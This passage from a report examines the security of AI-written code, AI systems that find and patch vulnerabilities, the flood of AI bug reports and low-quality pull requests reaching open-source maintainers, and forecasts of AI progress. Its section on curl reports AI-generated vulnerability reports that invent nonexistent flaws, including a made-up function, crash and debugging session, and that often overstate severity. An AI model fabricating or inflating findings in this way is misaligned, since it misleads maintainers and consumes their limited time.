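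A correlation can be close to 1 even when the difference is small. Opus 5.5 solved more than twice as many contest problems as gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, but its code had only 27% fewer maintainability issues (21.4 per thousand lines, compared with 29.2). The judge's ratings also need some caution, because the judge in Kadam's main tests was Opus 5.5, one of the models being compared.

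Two of the three security measures, CWEval and BaxBench, also favour capable models because they give credit only to code that works. A model can score higher by writing more working programs, even if its working programs are as easy to attack as before. The analyser counts don't have this problem, but they cover only the patterns that the analysers recognise.

SusVibes, a benchmark of tasks from real repositories, tests whether an agent's change works and then whether it is secure. Every leading model, open or closed, scored 38 to 44 percentage points lower on the security tests than on the functional tests. At that gap, a model whose code worked on 80% of the tasks would produce secure code on only about 40%, so about half of its working solutions would contain a vulnerability. Kadam also used FrontierCode, which deducts points for poor quality in working code, and there the models lost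 only 1 to 8 points.

The comparison covers models on sale in the same month, so it doesn't measure change over time. It shows that stronger models write safer code than weaker ones, and a developer's next model will probably be stronger. But correctness and quality don't always rise together from one version to the next. Kadam cites an analysis by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, in which a newer model passed more tests than its predecessor but its bugs were more severe.

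### The same security test for successive models

Veracode, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities and so benefits from concern about insecure code, has repeatedly tested the security of code written by AI models. It gives each model 80 coding tasks that can be solved securely or insecurely, covering four programming languages and four types of vulnerability. In 2025, models wrote insecure code in 45% of cases, a pass rate of 55%, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). The result was almost the same a year later, when Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gave an average pass rate of 56% over four rounds of testing and more than 100 models.

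The average over so many models doesn't hide much recent progress, even though a few new models barely change it. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), six of the eleven models added in 2026 passed between 50% and 53% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. Even if the other four had equalled GPT-5.5, the eleven would average only about 60%.

Veracode found that model size made almost no difference, with large, medium and small models all averaging between 51% and 53%, and that models built for coding did no better than general ones. This seems to contradict Kadam, but the two tests score different things. Nearly all the models in Veracode's tests can write code that compiles, as The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points out, so capable models can't score higher there by producing more working programs. Kadam's strongest models are also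 newer than GPT-5.5, which itself did much better than the rest. Most likely, the leading models are slowly writing more secure code, while the typical model is not.

If the failure rate stays constant, the number of new vulnerabilities grows in proportion to the amount of code written, and only better detection and repair can offset that growth.

### Systems that find and patch flaws

AI can also lower the count by repairing code that people or earlier models wrote. The best-controlled test was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew what there was to find, and scored the systems with a published algorithm.

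In the semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). In the final a year later, they found 54 and patched 43, by DARPA's count. The share of planted flaws found rose from 37% to 77%, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025), and the share of those found that were also patched rose from 68% to 80%. The finalists also found 18 real, unplanted flaws and supplied patches for 11 of them.

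Planted flaws may be easier to handle than real ones, so the later results on real software matter more. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA offered the finalists prizes for work on important software, and that by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and the database SQLite. One finalist team, FuzzingBrain, publishes its own tally of 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of these and patched 36. The systems had to change for this work because maintainers need readable reports, while the contest's scoring program needed only data.

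Anthropic's Project Glasswing has operated on a far larger scale. It uses Claude Mythos Preview to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software and in its partners' software. The table combines figures for open-source software that Anthropic published in May 2026 with figures from the company's disclosure dashboard, which appeared on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2026).

| Stage | Number |
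|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model reported | 23,019 |
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical ratings that reviewers checked | 1,752 |
| Checked findings that were real flaws | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Checked findings that really were high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers by 22 May | 1,596 |
| Disclosed flaws with a known patch by 22 May | 97 |

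Six outside security firms did most of the checking. About 9% of the findings they checked were false alarms, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had rated them. That is a good result for a reviewer, at least on the findings the model rated most serious, but nobody has reported a comparable rate for the other 16,800 findings.

Repair has lagged far behind discovery. After five months, only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, according to the security company VulnCheck, and 202 had a fix. Anthropic estimates that its findings include nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. At about 40 fixes a month, these would take eight years to repair, though the pace may well increase and some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

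Anthropic says human checking is the step that limits the rate. Maintainers are also short of time. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures because they needed more time to design patches, according to a passage of the company's report quoted by longform.social.

The security researcher Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic withholds the details. It is normal to keep a flaw secret until it is patched, since attackers could otherwise use it, but this means outsiders have to take most of the 90.6% on trust.

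An unrepaired flaw may also become more dangerous once models can find it, because attackers can use models too. None of these counts covers what happened after patching, including any new defects the repairs added.

### What reaches the maintainers

The quality of AI vulnerability reports can change quickly, as it did for curl, a tool that transfers data over networks and has many billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes an early period of polite, confident reports about flaws that did not exist. In one, the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented. On 1 February 2026, the project stopped paying for reports of real vulnerabilities, to remove the incentive to submit false ones.

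The reports kept coming, but they became much better. By September few were worthless, and many described real bugs, although the models often mislabeled ordinary bugs as security problems. The better reports made more work for the maintainers, because a plausible report takes longer to assess than an absurd one. Stenberg estimates that each takes hours to days. Fixing the bug is usually quick after that, but the reports rarely include a fix, even though current tools can write patches and tests. Several people often run the same tool and report the same bug.

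Stenberg quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking the findings would cost $128,000 at half an hour of an engineer's time for each, not including the cost of any fixes.

Whoever runs the scan can do this checking before contacting the project. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Some of the discarded findings may have been duplicates or trivial, so the figures don't show how many were false.

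Maintainers also have to deal with unwanted pull requests, which they call "slop" when they look like careless output from a model. A Linux Foundation Research survey suggests that about a quarter of incoming pull requests may be slop, and only 35% of projects have a formal policy that permits AI contributions (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). The problem is worst in the largest projects, whose maintainers now rank burnout as their main concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

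This problem may have passed its worst point. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the number of pull requests maintainers flagged as slop peaked in May 2026. Projects rarely merged these requests and typically closed them within three days, so review kept most of them out of the code but took up maintainers' time. The evidence that the problem has eased since May is weaker. Maintainers seldom gave a reason for flagging a request and sometimes relied on a feeling that it looked like AI, so they may have missed more of these requests as models improved.

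Evidence from the Linux kernel is more hopeful. In November 2026 its creator, Linus Torvalds, said that BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs inside it, had received more AI-written fixes than AI bug reports. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* notes that the kernel has more maintainers than most projects and sets a higher bar for contributions. A project with one overworked volunteer can't check patches as well, and an unchecked patch may add as many faults as it removes.

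### Forecasts and their results

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. Because progress seemed to be speeding up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November figure of 27 hours suggests that the January forecast was nearly right, but METR has since changed its tasks, and the uncertainty that ErnestScribbler calculated is wider than Cotra's central range of 15 to 40 hours.

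The post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted instead that growth in horizons, then about tenfold a year, would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent speed to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which could not continue once it took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. Doubling every 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase per year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by November, though the forecast extends through 2027.

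The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In the group's earlier forecasts, even the member who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) bases the change on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

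Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the estimate is strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected. It is only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could slow them down later even though it hasn't yet.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that benchmark trends describe real work. OpenAI and Google have published time horizons for tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of the gap may exist because employees' requests are vaguer and harder to check than benchmark tasks. But ordinary software work is similarly vague, so the internal figures are probably the better guide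 to it.

A faster research cycle would bring new models sooner, and Kadam's results suggest that these would write more correct and somewhat cleaner code. But the software in use will get better only if repair keeps up. Stenberg expects the number of vulnerability reports to keep rising and backlogs to grow, because the tools will keep improving while the number of maintainers grows more slowly. The number of reports should eventually fall, since most of these bugs are old and new finds already tend to be less serious.

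Stenberg gives no dates for the prediction, but it could be tested with curl's records, which show the time between reports and the age of each vulnerability when it was reported. If models are working through a limited stock of old flaws, confirmed reports should eventually become rarer and involve newer flaws. If reports of newer flaws instead become more frequent while the search effort stays about the same, new code is adding flaws faster than before.
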